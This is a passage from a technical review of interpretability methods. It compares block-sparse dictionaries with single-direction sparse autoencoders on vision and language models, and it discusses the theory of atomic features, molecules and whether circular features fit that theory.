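Group $k$ has an encoder $E_k$ and a decoder $D_k$, and their product $W_k = D_k E_k$ maps an activation to the group's contribution to the reconstruction. The singular values of $W_k$ indicate how strongly the group passes on each of its dimensions. For every group, SASA's loss includes a multiple of the sum of these values, called the nuclear norm. Training therefore shrinks a dimension if it reduces the reconstruction error by less than it adds to the penalty.

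Dalili and Mahdavi tested the penalty on artificial sums of features with one to eight dimensions, using groups of width 10. Without the penalty, the groups that matched one-dimensional features had an average effective rank of 7.1, meaning that about seven dimensions accounted for 90% of the map's squared size. The penalty reduced this to 4.2, while the average for eight-dimensional features fell only from 8.1 to 7.9. The penalty therefore acts mostly on groups with excess dimensions, but it still leaves the groups for one-dimensional features with about three too many.

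They also prove that SASA's loss favours keeping a feature whole, whereas the standard autoencoder loss favours splitting it. The theorem covers one feature spread evenly over a sphere in its subspace, with one group active at a time and at least as many dimensions in each group as in the feature's subspace. If the penalty is small enough, every optimal solution sends almost all inputs to a single group that spans this subspace. For example, on a circle of radius 1 with a penalty weight of 0.1, one group can reach a loss of 0.19. Two groups that each take two opposite quarters of the circle can only reach 0.33, because each quarter still varies in both dimensions of the plane and the penalty applies to both dimensions in each group.

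The theorem does not extend to sums of features, so an encoder that computes all the norms in one pass might pick the wrong groups. Dalili and Mahdavi leave that problem open.

### Why a mixture cannot represent a sum

Two other methods from 2026 use multidimensional units. SMixAE, by Francel, divides a wide hidden layer into "experts" and compresses each expert to a few coordinates. Like a block-sparse featurizer, it keeps the experts whose coordinates have the largest norms. However, it passes the hidden layer through a rectifier and selects experts across a batch of inputs instead of separately for each input.

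The mixture of factor analyzers (MFA) has a different underlying model. It dates from 1996, and Shafran, Ronen and colleagues applied it to language models in *From Directions to Regions* (2026). It divides activation space into regions, each with a centre $\mu_c$ and a few directions of variation, the columns of $W_c$. To generate an activation, the model picks one region $c$ with probability $\pi_c$ (the mixture weight) and then a point near that region's centre:

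$$x = \mu_c + W_c z + \text{noise}$$

In MFA, each activation comes from only one region. MFA computes the probability that each region produced the activation, then averages the regions' reconstructions, weighted by these probabilities. The probabilities sum to one because they express uncertainty about which region is responsible.

Suppose weekdays use the first two dimensions of a four-dimensional space, colours use the last two, and both regions are centred at zero. A text about a red Tuesday might have the activation (0.62, 0.78, 1, 0). The weekday region can reconstruct (0.62, 0.78, 0, 0), and the colour region can reconstruct (0, 0, 1, 0). Their sum equals the activation, but their average is (0.31, 0.39, 0.5, 0), which has both features at half strength. Weighting the average unequally would bring one feature closer to full strength but weaken the other.

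MFA could use a separate region for each combination of features, but the number of combinations grows quickly. If four of 128 features are active at a time, there are about 10.7 million combinations. MFA is the special case of the spike-and-slab model in which exactly one block is active.

### Recovering known shapes

Fel and colleagues compared their three featurizers with SMixAE, MFA and a TopK autoencoder on artificial data with 128 known features in a 128-dimensional space. Half the features were line segments and half were curved shapes such as circles, spheres and helices. Their dimensions add up to about 237, so they have to overlap, unlike the 48 shapes of Bhalla and colleagues. Each data point was the sum of one point from each of four features, with no noise added.

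For each feature, the researchers found the block whose activity best predicted whether the feature was present. They then measured $R^2$, the share of the variance in the feature's contribution that this block alone could reconstruct. The TopK autoencoder could use as many of its best-fitting directions as the feature had dimensions.

| Method | Average $R^2$ | After a repair |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares with the true subspaces | 0.99 | |
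| The three block-sparse featurizers | 0.93 to 0.97 | |
| SMixAE | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| TopK autoencoder | 0.53 | |
| MFA | 0.38 | 0.88 |

The repairs suggest why the other methods did worse. For SMixAE, Fel and colleagues allowed negative coordinates and selected experts separately for each input. For MFA, they kept the learned subspaces but added the best-fitting ones instead of averaging. So MFA had found useful subspaces and failed mainly because of how it combined them. Fel and colleagues call the MFA repair a heuristic, however, because adding subspaces contradicts MFA's model.

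The data came from the same additive model that block-sparse featurizers assume, so the test favours them. The test shows that these featurizers can find the features if activations are sums of this kind. Data in which each activation belongs to one of several separate clusters would suit MFA better.

### Description length

Real activations come without a list of true features, so Fel and colleagues needed another way to choose between dictionaries. Reconstruction error does not help, because it falls whenever a dictionary has more blocks, more active blocks or more dimensions per block. They used the number of bits needed to transmit an activation to a set accuracy:

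$$L = \log_2\binom{G}{k} + L(z) + L(r) + \frac{1}{N}L(D)$$

The first term is the description length of the choice of which $k$ of the $G$ blocks are active. $L(z)$ is the description length of their coordinates, and $L(r)$ is that of the residual, the part of the activation that the blocks do not reconstruct. $L(D)$ is the description length of the dictionary, divided among the $N$ activations that share it.

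In a dictionary of 32,768 directions with 64 active at a time, naming the active ones takes $\log_2\binom{32768}{64} \approx 664$ bits. If the same directions are grouped into 8,192 blocks of four, with 16 blocks active, naming the active blocks takes $\log_2\binom{8192}{16} \approx 164$ bits. Both codes have 64 active coordinates, but the block code uses about 500 fewer bits because each label identifies four directions.

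The block code usually leaves a larger residual than the ordinary autoencoder, which can pick any 64 directions. The block code has to take them in fixed groups of four, even if an activation needs only one direction from some of the groups. Encoding a residual dimension with variance $v$ takes about $\frac{1}{2}\log_2(v/\delta)$ bits, where $\delta$ is the variance one is willing to ignore. In a space of 768 dimensions, the 500-bit saving disappears if the residual needs an average of 0.65 more bits per dimension.

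Enlarging the blocks while keeping the number of active blocks the same changes the trade-off. The residual shrinks because larger subspaces leave less unexplained. The coordinate term grows because each active block has more coordinates to transmit, and the dictionary term grows too.

Fel and colleagues made this comparison on DINOv3, a vision model trained on images without labels. To choose $\delta$, they rounded its activations more and more coarsely and checked how well linear readouts still worked. Image classification and part labelling were almost unaffected as long as $R^2$ stayed above about 0.8. Depth estimation needed an $R^2$ of about 0.9 to keep 95% of its accuracy. They therefore ignored 20% of the variance in the main comparison, and repeated the comparison at stricter levels.

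Fel and colleagues trained 288 dictionaries, with 4,096 to 32,768 blocks and 1 to 32 dimensions per block. With the Grassmannian featurizer, the description was shortest at two to four dimensions per block, and the best block size shrank as the number of blocks grew. With the vanilla featurizer, it was shortest at one to three dimensions, so in some settings single directions were as good as or better than blocks. The minima were shallow, and the researchers are more confident in the general advantage of blocks than in any particular block size.

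The published curves vary the block size while holding the number of blocks and the number of active blocks fixed. The naming term is then the same for every block size, so the 500-bit saving does not affect the shape of each curve. Larger blocks do better on these curves because they reduce the residual term by more than they increase the coordinate term, and because they give the dictionary more directions in total. Comparing dictionaries with equal numbers of directions, as in the worked example, is a fairer test of grouping.

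### How many dimensions a concept uses

A 16-dimensional block may use only a few of its dimensions. Fel and colleagues measured how many with the stable rank, which is 1 if all the variation in a block lies along one line and 16 if it is spread evenly over all 16 dimensions. On DINOv3, the average stable rank levelled off between two and four, near three, even when blocks had 16 dimensions. They suggest that this number may reflect the spatial tasks that vision models perform.

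The number of dimensions a block appears to use depends on the measure, though. The stable rank is sensitive to the largest direction of variation and gives little weight to many small ones. The effective rank, computed from the entropy of the variances, gives small directions more weight. At width 16, it was around ten for the vanilla and Grassmannian featurizers, or about 60% to 66% of the available dimensions. A typical block therefore seems to have a few strong dimensions and many weak ones. For the Group Lasso featurizer, which pushes each block towards a few directions, the effective rank was only about 2.7.

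Fel, Kowal and Byun, in *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, conclude that most concepts in the models are multidimensional. The blocks' average stable rank of three supports this only if each block holds one concept. The loss does not prevent a block from merging several, and when two one-dimensional concepts usually occur together, identifying one shared block takes less information than identifying two separate ones. A dimension count alone cannot distinguish such a pair from a single two-dimensional concept, so one would also need a test like irreducibility.

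Individual blocks provide more direct evidence. Fel and colleagues rendered twelve 3D models, such as a bunny and a teapot, while moving the sun around them. In a dictionary with three dimensions per block, one block tracked the amount of sunlight on the object and another tracked the amount of shadow. Both were active for all twelve models, so they represent lighting rather than the objects. The norm of the sunlight block followed the true brightness at every height of the sun, so here the norm indicates the concept's value as well as its presence.

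Blocks also detected image classes better than single directions did, and their activity varied more smoothly across an image. With 64 active blocks, activity maps were about five times smoother for four-dimensional blocks than for single directions. The classification result is less clear, because the researchers fitted a direction within each block to the class they wanted to detect, which isn't possible when each unit is a single direction.

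### The curve detectors of InceptionV1

The curve detectors in InceptionV1, an older image classifier, provide a test on a feature that researchers already understood. In 2020, Cammarata and colleagues described this family of neurons, each of which responds to curves in a narrow range of orientations. Gorton later applied sparse autoencoders to the same network and found directions that filled most of the gaps between the neurons. The neurons and the directions both divide the full 360 degrees into pieces.

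Fel and colleagues trained a Grassmannian featurizer with 16 dimensions per block and found one block that was active at every orientation. As they rotated an artificial curve through 360 degrees, the block's contribution traced a closed loop. They split this loop into Fourier modes, which are waves that repeat a whole number of times per turn:

| Mode | Repeats every | Share of variance in the block | Share in the raw response | Share in the control |
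|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 360° | 59% | 44% | 66% |
| 2 | 180° | 18% | 26% | 0.04% |
| 3 | 120° | 12% | 17% | 0.04% |

Any closed loop is a sum of such waves, so finding higher modes could be an artefact. To test whether noise explained them, the researchers gave the same block a response that contained only the first mode plus random noise, with as much energy outside the first mode as the real response had. The second and third modes almost vanished, which rules out noise as the explanation. The block also contains less of these modes than the network's raw response to the curves does, so the block did not create them.

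Some curve-detecting neurons respond equally to a curve and to the same curve turned by 180 degrees, which had been a puzzle. The second mode explains this, because a neuron that reads only that mode would respond equally to both.

Fel and colleagues argue that the many narrow detectors are an artefact of the method, not a property of the network. This is reasonable for the autoencoder's directions, but the neurons are part of the network and do respond to narrow ranges of orientation. The modes are consistent with both descriptions, because a ring of evenly spaced detectors with identical response curves would also trace a loop with several modes, whose strengths depend on the width of the detectors. The block adds a single entry that contains the whole range, so the order of the orientations is visible in the dictionary.

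### Subspaces in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B

Dalili and Mahdavi ran the most careful comparison for language models, using layer 7 of GPT-2 small. They trained SASA and three ordinary autoencoders (TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka) on the same 300 million tokens, each with 24,576 directions and 120 active coordinates. SASA arranged its directions in 4,096 groups of six and used 20 groups at a time.

Several of their measures concern absorption, a failure related to feature splitting. Suppose one direction represents words that start with S. It might be inactive on "snake" because another direction, specific to that word, already includes the first-letter information. The general direction then misses some words that its label covers. "Full" absorption counts cases in which all the main directions for a letter are inactive while another direction supplies much of the information. "Mean" absorption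 also counts cases in which the main directions are active but too weak. Dalili and Mahdavi ran the standard test on first letters and a new one on ten families of concepts, including weekdays, countries and colours.

| Measure | SASA | Best ordinary autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction quality preserved | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| Mean absorption, first letters | 11.3% | 21.7% |
| Full absorption, first letters | 8.7% | 21.4% |
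| Mean absorption, concept families | 23.9% | 46.4% |
| Full absorption, concept families | 10.9% | 25.0% |
| Accuracy at identifying the family member | 86.2% | 68.9% |
| Accuracy of written descriptions | 83.2% | 88.4% |

SASA's advantage on first letters depends on the settings. With 60 active coordinates instead of 120, mean absorption was 9.1% for BatchTopK and 10.7% for SASA. On concept families, SASA had the lowest mean absorption at every size and sparsity in the published sweep. But the scoring compares a group of six directions, treated as one unit, with single directions, and the group is less likely to have gaps. Group width seems to matter, because reducing it from six to two raised SASA's mean absorption on families from 23.9% to 43.4%, close to the best ordinary result.

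For weekdays, the test of family members takes the group that best detects day names and uses a linear classifier to identify the day from the group's six coordinates. This test is fairer because an ordinary autoencoder may also use up to six directions. SASA's lead of 17 percentage points therefore comes from having the relevant directions together in one unit. When the ordinary autoencoder may use 24 directions, the lead shrinks to 8 points, so much of the information is present in the ordinary dictionary but spread across more directions.

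SASA groups are better at indicating a concept's value, but their activity is somewhat harder to describe in words. Of the measures used, written description is the closest to what researchers meant by monosemanticity in 2023. In this test, a language model describes when a unit is active and then uses the description to predict the unit's activity on new texts. For a SASA group, activity means the size of the group's contribution, which indicates whether the concept is present. Dalili and Mahdavi suggest that a group with several related values is harder to sum up in one description.

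Group 1473 in GPT-2 responds to days, months, years and seasons, which occupy different regions of its six-dimensional subspace. It is much more compact than the 35 directions, in three clusters, that Engels and colleagues needed for days, months and years. Whether it is one feature depends on the definition. "Expressions of time" describes the group well, but requiring features to be irreducible might split it into several, since a text can mention a month without mentioning a weekday. Six dimensions are also too few to capture all the variation in GPT-2's activations on prompts about time, where explaining 90% of the variance took 14 principal components.

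In Mistral 7B, SASA had less first-letter absorption than the dictionary that Engels and colleagues had used. Mean absorption fell from 66.1% to 25.9% and full absorption from 17.0% to 4.4%. However, the older dictionary had about 285 active directions per token, while SASA had 80 active coordinates. In the GPT-2 experiments, BatchTopK's mean absorption rose from 9.1% to 32.4% as the number of active directions increased from 60 to 240, so sparsity alone could account for a large part of the difference in Mistral. One SASA group in Mistral preserved the circle of months. Removing a month group's subspace from the model's state cut the probability of a month name from 86% to 41%, which shows that the model uses what the group contains.

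The Mistral dictionary also had half as many directions as the older one and was trained on half as much text, yet it preserved slightly more of the model's prediction quality (95.1% against 94.1%). In GPT-2, halving both lowered this figure by about one percentage point. The amount of text matters because every activation requires a pass through the language model. For Mistral, these passes took about 25 times as long as training SASA on the activations.

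Dalili and Mahdavi offer a proof that subspaces need less data, but it is of little use for features of ordinary size. For a four-dimensional feature in GPT-2, with an error of 10% and 95% confidence, their guarantee requires about 2.1 million samples. The minimum they derive for single directions is only about 10,000, with an unspecified constant set to 1. The guarantee becomes smaller than the minimum for single directions at seven dimensions. The guarantee is also very loose, since the theorem assumes no noise, in which case four samples almost always determine a four-dimensional subspace exactly.

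### Fixed sizes and flat blocks

All of these dictionaries require choosing the block size before training. The first three modes of the InceptionV1 curve span six dimensions, so a three-dimensional block could not have held them. A block that is too wide wastes coordinates. On the artificial data where a TopK autoencoder needed 647 directions for each 16-dimensional feature, SASA needed about two groups of width eight. But SASA reconstructed only 91.6% of the variance of the one-dimensional features, compared with 99.6% for TopK, because every active group used eight coordinates even when the feature needed only one.

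A block is also flat, whatever the shape of the feature inside it, and the dictionary does not record which points of the weekday plane occur. A block dictionary removes the need to search for the pieces of a manifold, but researchers still have to find the manifold's shape within the block. Fel and colleagues do this by plotting a block's contributions along their principal components. Dalili and Mahdavi acknowledge that finding a subspace does not provide meaningful coordinates within it and that they often had to inspect groups by hand.

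Fel and colleagues tested their featurizers only on image models. They suspect that blocks applied directly to language or video would fit poorly, as single directions do for manifolds, because features in those domains may be hierarchical, overlap or change over time. SASA's results show that blocks can still be used in language models, at least for families such as weekdays and countries, where one would expect a concept to have several values. But SASA compares blocks only with single directions, so Fel and colleagues could still be right, and a unit designed for sequences might do better than both.

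SASA's worse reconstruction is consistent with some mismatch. In GPT-2, SASA lost 1.3% of the model's prediction quality, while BatchTopK lost 0.3%. Naming the active units takes about 179 bits for SASA's 20 groups and 1,089 bits for 120 separate directions, so the groups would probably give the shorter description if the required accuracy is low enough. If the required accuracy is high, encoding SASA's larger residual could take up the 910 bits saved.

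## The case that single directions are the basic units

Researchers build block dictionaries because ordinary dictionaries break multidimensional features into pieces. Kenny Peng, Jon Kleinberg and Nikhil Garg argue that this happens mostly when a dictionary is too small or allows too few active directions, and that single directions may be the right unit. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (October 2026), they assume that a network builds its activations from single directions, prove what dictionaries should then look like, and test the predictions on two large models.

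### The postulate

The postulate starts from the sparse sum $x(t) = A z(t)$, with $M$ features, called atoms, as the columns of $A$ and at most $K$ of them present at once. It adds a condition on $A$, called the lower restricted isometry property. For some fixed $\gamma$ between 0 and 1,

$$\lVert A v \rVert \ge \gamma \lVert v \rVert \quad \text{for every } v \text{ with at most } 2K \text{ non-zero entries}$$

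The vector $v$ stands for the difference between two codes with $K$ entries each, so its entries may be negative and the limit is $2K$. If two different codes gave the same activation, their difference would be a non-zero $v$ with $Av = 0$, which the condition forbids. Every activation therefore has exactly one code. The triangle of three directions in a plane fails the condition when $K$ is 2 or more, because its directions sum to zero.

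The postulate requires only that some function, not necessarily a dot product, can recover the strengths. This lowers the number of dimensions needed from roughly $K^2 \log M$, which Garg and colleagues found for dot products, to around $K \log(M/K)$. For 131,072 features with 128 present at once, these come to about 190,000 and 890, ignoring constants. The models in the experiments have 3,072 and 4,096 dimensions.

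### Why the atoms would be unique

Suppose someone proposes a rival dictionary with $m$ directions that reproduces every activation exactly and never uses more than $k$ of them at a time. The uniqueness theorem compares it with the atoms under an assumption called richness: every set of $K$ atoms occurs together on some inputs, in amounts so varied that no finite collection of smaller subspaces contains them all. Then:

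- The rival cannot have $k$ smaller than $K$.
- If $m = M$ and $k = K$, the rival consists of the same atoms, perhaps in a different order.
- If $m$ is smaller than $M$, the rival must use at least $2K$ directions on some input.

Mathematicians had already proved the result for dictionaries of equal size. The proof for smaller dictionaries assumes that $k$ is less than $2K$ and connects each atom to the rival directions needed to build it. Any group of up to $2K$ atoms is linearly independent, so building it requires at least as many rival directions as it has atoms. By richness, building any $K$ atoms requires at most $k$ rival directions in total. Peng and colleagues show from these two facts that each atom can be assigned a different rival direction, so the rival dictionary has at least $M$ directions. They proved restricted versions of their theorems themselves, used AI to prove the full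 versions, and checked the results in the proof assistant Lean.

For almost every choice of $M$ atomic directions, shrinking the dictionary far more than doubles the number of directions needed on some input. A smaller dictionary with $m$ directions must use at least $1 + (d-1)(M-m)/M$ of them on some input, where $d$ is the number of dimensions and $m$ is larger than $d$. In a space of 3,072 dimensions, a dictionary with a tenth fewer directions needs at least 309 of them on some input.

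Peng and colleagues compare the problem to designing a vocabulary. Someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day might coin the word "sidewalktree", which saves a word whenever the two appear together. But to describe a tree on its own, they would need to add a second word such as "nosidewalk", and that description would be as long as using "tree" and "sidewalk" for the original scene. Keeping the two ordinary words is therefore better, but only because trees and sidewalks also occur apart, which richness guarantees. The theorem does not rule out dictionaries that are larger than the atomic one and use more directions per input.

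### What a growing dictionary should find

Trained dictionaries only approximate the activations, and they probably have far fewer directions than there are atoms. The recovery principle covers this case. Let $p_i$ be the share of inputs on which atom $i$ is present, and let $T(m)$ be the sum of these shares over all atoms except the $m$ most common. A dictionary of size $m$ whose error is within a constant factor of the best possible recovers every atom with

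$$p_i \ge C\, T(m)$$

where $C$ does not depend on $m$ or $M$. Recovery means that some dictionary direction points almost the same way as the atom and is active on almost the same inputs. As the dictionary grows, $T(m)$ shrinks, so the recovered atoms form a lengthening list that starts with the most common.

The guarantee is weak. If an atom's frequency is inversely proportional to the square of its rank, making the dictionary four times as large only doubles the number of atoms it is guaranteed to recover. On simulated data, trained autoencoders recovered many more atoms than the theorem guarantees. The theorem also assumes that the dictionary uses the correct $K$, that no atom always accompanies another, and that the strengths of the atoms present vary over all combinations.

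Hierarchies break the second of these assumptions, since a text about dogs is also about pets. Peng and colleagues prove a separate theorem for them, but it guarantees less. If "dog" never occurs without "pet", then for any $\lambda \ge 0$

$$z_{pet}\, a_{pet} + z_{dog}\, a_{dog} = (z_{pet} + \lambda z_{dog})\, a_{pet} + z_{dog}\,(a_{dog} - \lambda a_{pet})$$

The right-hand side has a different dog direction, but that direction is active on the same texts, and the right-hand side uses the same number of directions. So we can use the theorem to determine when the dog feature is active, but not its exact direction. Activations determine the plane that contains "pet" and "dog" better than they determine the dog direction within it.

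### Three tests on two embedding models

Peng and colleagues tested the theory on gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b, models that turn a whole text into one vector. They trained TopK autoencoders on vectors for about 90 million texts, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 directions. The autoencoders could use up to 32 directions per text with the smallest dictionaries and up to 128 with the largest. Two directions from different dictionaries counted as a match if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7, and each direction could have at most one match.

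The theory predicts that many directions in a small dictionary will reappear in all the larger ones:

| Dictionary size | Persistent directions, Gemini | Persistent directions, Nemotron |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 59.2% | 50.6% |
| 4,096 | 72.6% | 69.4% |
| 32,768 | 48.5% | 38.9% |

About 70% of directions persist at size 4,096. The share is lower at 32,768, even though directions there need matches in only two larger dictionaries to count as persisting. This is compatible with the theory, because larger dictionaries contain more rare features, which the theory's guarantees don't cover, and dictionaries of this size already differ considerably between training runs. At sizes from 16,384 upwards, common features were much more likely to persist than rare ones, as the theory would suggest. But this supports the theory less than it seems to, because almost any method would estimate common features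 more reliably.

The prediction held for most features in simulations, where atoms certainly exist. With data made from 4,096 independent atoms, 94% to 96% of features had a counterpart with similar activity in every larger dictionary, at a threshold of 0.8. For the real models, the figures at size 4,096 were 60% and 66%, even at the easier threshold of 0.7. The gap has several possible explanations, because the simulated data were much simpler, but the real embeddings do not behave like a clean sum of atoms.

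If single directions are the basic units, dictionaries trained on different texts should also share features. Pairs of dictionaries with 16,384 directions each, trained on different collections of text, shared between 26% and 59% of their directions. Principal components fitted to the same collections shared at most 15%, with a median of 1%. This rules out the explanation that the collections were so similar that any method would find the same directions. But principal components are a weak baseline, because they have to be perpendicular and their order depends on the variance in each collection. Some of the collections also overlapped.

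A cosine similarity of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of 46 degrees, which is loose enough that fragments of a manifold could be counted as persistent atoms. For example, if one dictionary covers a flat circle with eight evenly spaced directions and another uses the same eight shifted by 22.5 degrees, every direction has a partner with a similarity of 0.92. All eight match, even though the dictionaries have none in common. Peng and colleagues also tried a stricter rule that would exclude these cases, because it counts a pair only if neither direction has another partner above the threshold. Under that rule, dictionaries trained on different texts still shared 25% to 57% of their directions, so shifted fragments of this kind cannot account for most of the matches.

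The remaining prediction is that large dictionaries contain both broad features and the narrower ones beneath them. Peng and colleagues tested this on three hierarchies: the first letters of 200,000 English words, the countries and continents of 69,182 cities, and the biological classification of 123,495 species. For every category, they chose the single direction that best detected it and measured F1 on new examples. Average F1 was highest at one of the two largest dictionary sizes at every level of all three hierarchies. For cities, they had to embed questions such as "what continent is Paris in", because no dictionary reliably detected the continent from other inputs.

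Some broad features disappeared at middle sizes and came back later. The table gives the share of words with each beginning on which the best direction for "starts with a" was active:

| Dictionary size | Active directions allowed | ah | ab | ap | as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 32 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 128 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

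The largest dictionary differs from the others in both size and number of active directions. When Peng and colleagues allowed 128 active directions at every size, the dip disappeared. They conclude that splitting may result mainly from allowing too few active directions. If so, practitioners could avoid much of it without enormous dictionaries, but the return of the lost features is poor evidence for an effect of size itself.

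### Molecules

To explain the dip, Peng and colleagues suggest that small dictionaries learn "molecules", directions that mix several atoms. Suppose a text about a cat contains the atoms "pet" and "cat", and a text about a dog contains "pet" and "dog", all at right angles and at strength 1. What a dictionary learns depends on how many directions it can spare for this family:

| Directions available | What the dictionary learns | Active per text | Squared error |
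|---|---|---|---|
| One | 2 pet + cat + dog (rescaled) | 1 | 0.5 |
| Two | pet + cat; pet + dog (rescaled) | 1 | 0 |
| Three | pet; cat; dog | 2 | 0 |

A dictionary with one direction has a unit that is active for all pets. With two directions, it reconstructs both texts perfectly but has no unit for pets in general, so the broad feature seems to have split. With three, the broad feature can return, but the separate atoms need two active directions per text, while the molecules need only one. A tight limit on active directions therefore favours molecules even in a large dictionary, which is why the dip depends on that limit.

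The account also covers some polysemantic directions. One direction in the Gemini dictionary of size 4,096 is active on texts about mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers films. Peng and colleagues rebuilt it from directions in the largest dictionary. The largest weights were 0.68 on a direction for the word "transform", 0.20 on one for the film franchise, 0.17 on one for change and 0.16 on one for electrical transformers. The full reconstruction used 17 directions, some possibly with negative weights, so these four make the molecule look simpler than it is. The method also assumes that the directions in the largest dictionary are atoms, but they could themselves be molecules.

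If related directions look similar because they share an atom, the similarity should fade once the atom has its own direction. Among the directions for "a" and for two-letter beginnings that start with "a", the median cosine similarity fell from 0.144 in the dictionary of size 32,768 to 0.008 in the dictionary of size 131,072. However, the larger dictionary again allowed twice as many active directions.

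Features may split because they are molecules or because the dictionary fragments a manifold. As dictionaries grow, molecules should break up into atoms that then stay the same, whereas directions that tile a continuous curve can always become narrower. Tracking the directions for a continuous quantity, such as temperature, across dictionary sizes would help to tell these explanations apart.

### What happens to a circle

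Peng and colleagues regard manifolds as compatible with their theory, but they do not work through how a circular feature would meet its conditions. Their definitions make it possible to work this out for the weekday circle. The argument below is a deduction from those definitions, not a published theorem.

If the circle is flat and centred on zero, the postulate fails. Any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent, so some combination of them equals zero without all the weights being zero. The isometry condition rules this out when $K$ is at least 2, so the plane can contain at most two atoms. Two atoms with positive strengths cannot reach the whole circle. Atoms from outside the plane do not help, because if two opposite points on the circle both had valid codes, adding the codes would give a non-zero code for the zero vector with at most $2K$ non-zero entries, which the isometry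 condition also rules out.

The raised version of the circle, which has a third coordinate for the presence of a weekday, can satisfy the postulate because the three perpendicular directions that capture it are linearly independent. Seven directions, one for each day, would still fail because a three-dimensional space has at most three linearly independent directions.

But neither dictionary is rich. Richness requires sets of atoms that include one of the three perpendicular directions without the others, and these three are always active together. The seven day directions are each active alone, so Monday and Thursday never occur together. The recovery principle no longer applies either, because it needs strengths that vary over all combinations, and on a circle a single angle determines all of them.

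Without richness, the atoms are no longer unique. The three perpendicular directions can rebuild every day with positive strengths even after being rotated by any angle around the vertical axis. There are therefore infinitely many dictionaries with the same size and the same number of active directions, and none is more atomic than the others. So the theory could be right about features that combine freely and still fail to identify atoms for weekdays in the same network.

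Real curves are less clear-cut. If the loop of months bends through many dimensions, the twelve month directions can be linearly independent and meet the isometry condition. But if most of those bends are slight, $\gamma$ is close to zero and the theorems' guarantees are very weak.

Some evidence suggests that directions are not as stable as the theory needs them to be. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that the GPT-2 dictionary directions that fail to reappear between training runs still concentrate in a reproducible subspace. This fits the view that the directions are arbitrary axes within a fixed subspace. But the subspace has several hundred dimensions, so the finding is not evidence for small units such as planes.

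Peng and colleagues answer the manifold objection with two demonstrations. They embedded all 366 dates of the year and kept only the strengths of twelve month-related directions from the largest Gemini dictionary. A plot of these strengths recovered the date structure visible in the original embeddings, without using information about where the directions point. The strengths of eight colour directions similarly recovered the structure of 374 strong colours written as hexadecimal codes. These directions were also active for colour words in several languages and for paintings.

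This shows that single directions can carry the information in a manifold, but directions that only tile the manifold would carry it too. If twelve overlapping directions each cover a stretch of any loop, their strengths will also trace a loop. Peng and colleagues also chose the directions by exploratory inspection. Atoms would have better support over tiles if the boundaries between the eight colours stayed in place when the dictionary grew or the training data changed. Dates are a less informative test than colours, because the name of the month changes abruptly between January 31 and February 1.

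Some circles may still be arrangements of separate units, each with its own direction. In a study by Prieto and colleagues, a small network stored twelve features whose correlations formed a cycle. With fewer than six dimensions, the network arranged the features' directions in a circle. With six to ten, it used pairs of opposite directions, and with twelve, it put every feature at a right angle to the rest. In this case, the circle was a way to fit the features into few dimensions, and it disappeared when the network had enough of them.

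The three main tests do not show how common each case is. Letters, countries and species are discrete categories, so continuous concepts appear only in the two demonstrations. Text embeddings may also differ from the states inside a language model, which Peng and colleagues propose testing next. *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* (2025) examines the internal states of the language models Gemma and Llama, using a different definition of an atom, and reports units that are more accurate and stable than neurons or ordinary dictionary features. But a review, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), notes that the known curved and multidimensional examples limit the one-direction description but do not show how common such cases are.

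### Whether networks have atoms at all

In 2024, Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, questioned the claim that a network's whole computation consists of directions, each with a meaning that people can understand on its own. He accepted the weaker claim that networks represent many things as directions.

One of his examples is a counter. A program that repeats a step may need to track how many times it has done so, and a network could give this number its own direction. Looking at the texts that activate the direction would reveal little, because the number means something only within the procedure. The direction would therefore be an atom but not monosemantic in the usual sense.

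Smith goes further with an example from chess. AlphaZero, a program that combines a neural network with a search through future moves, may prefer one move because a long search found a better result for it. The system as a whole knows which move is better, but it may have no internal variable that contains the reason. Smith calls such knowledge "tacit", a term he takes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, and argues that language models could have it too.

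Another question is which level of description counts as atomic. *Or, partly against discussion about generic “features” in mechanistic interpretability* places features on a spectrum from memorised inputs to the true primitives of a computation, using the example of blue eggs, blue cubes, red eggs and red cubes. A dictionary could have one direction for each kind of object, or one for each colour and each shape. Both dictionaries have four directions, but the first uses one to represent each object and the second uses two. The uniqueness theorem would favour colours and shapes only if they occurred in every combination, including red with blue. If every object has exactly one colour and one shape, the theorem's richness condition fails and the four compound directions give the shorter description, even if the network computes colour and shape separately.

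In the discussion of Smith's argument, one person argued that we should expect single directions where a network has to make a decision, because the boundary between the two outcomes has only one direction perpendicular to it. The same reasoning allows larger subspaces where the network combines information without deciding anything. Smith replied that this was an empirical question, and that the best reason to believe in directions was the number of robust examples people had found.

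Another commenter doubted that any experiment could distinguish a network without atoms from one whose atoms people cannot interpret. One answer was to look for a structure that the network clearly uses but that is not a direction, such as the circles described by Engels and colleagues. Finding one would count against one-dimensional atoms, though not against atoms that are subspaces.

Smith also pointed out that if the strong claim is true, sufficiently large dictionaries should converge on the same features. At the time, he knew of no evidence for this, even in toy models. The persistent directions in the Gemini and Nemotron dictionaries are now partial evidence for it. Smith later thought that the claim that networks work with atoms was easier to defend without the claim that people can interpret them, but he remained sceptical. Persistence does not answer his chess example, because it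 shows that dictionaries agree about what an activation contains, not that the network uses those directions in its computation.

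## How the number of features depends on the unit

If single directions are the basic units, the number of features in a network is the number of atoms, and a good enough dictionary should list them. If the units are planes or curves, the same activations give a different number. Even the weekday circle has several possible counts:

| Unit | Count | What the number counts |
|---|---|---|
| One direction per day | 7 | Positions that have a name |
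| Directions that tile the circle | 4, 8, 24 or more | Dictionary entries spent on the circle |
| Axes | 2 | Dimensions the circle spans |
| Plane | 1 | Subspaces |
| Circle | 1 | Concepts with a range of values |
| Rays | Infinitely many | Possible values |

The second row depends on the dictionary as much as on the network. Michaud and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders with 4, 8 and 24 entries on points from a circle. The entries spread out around the circle, each active on its own arc. Larger dictionaries had a slightly lower loss, which stopped falling only after dozens of entries. In a similar experiment, Engels and colleagues found that an autoencoder with only two entries used both for every point and moved its offset so that neither entry's strength had to be negative.

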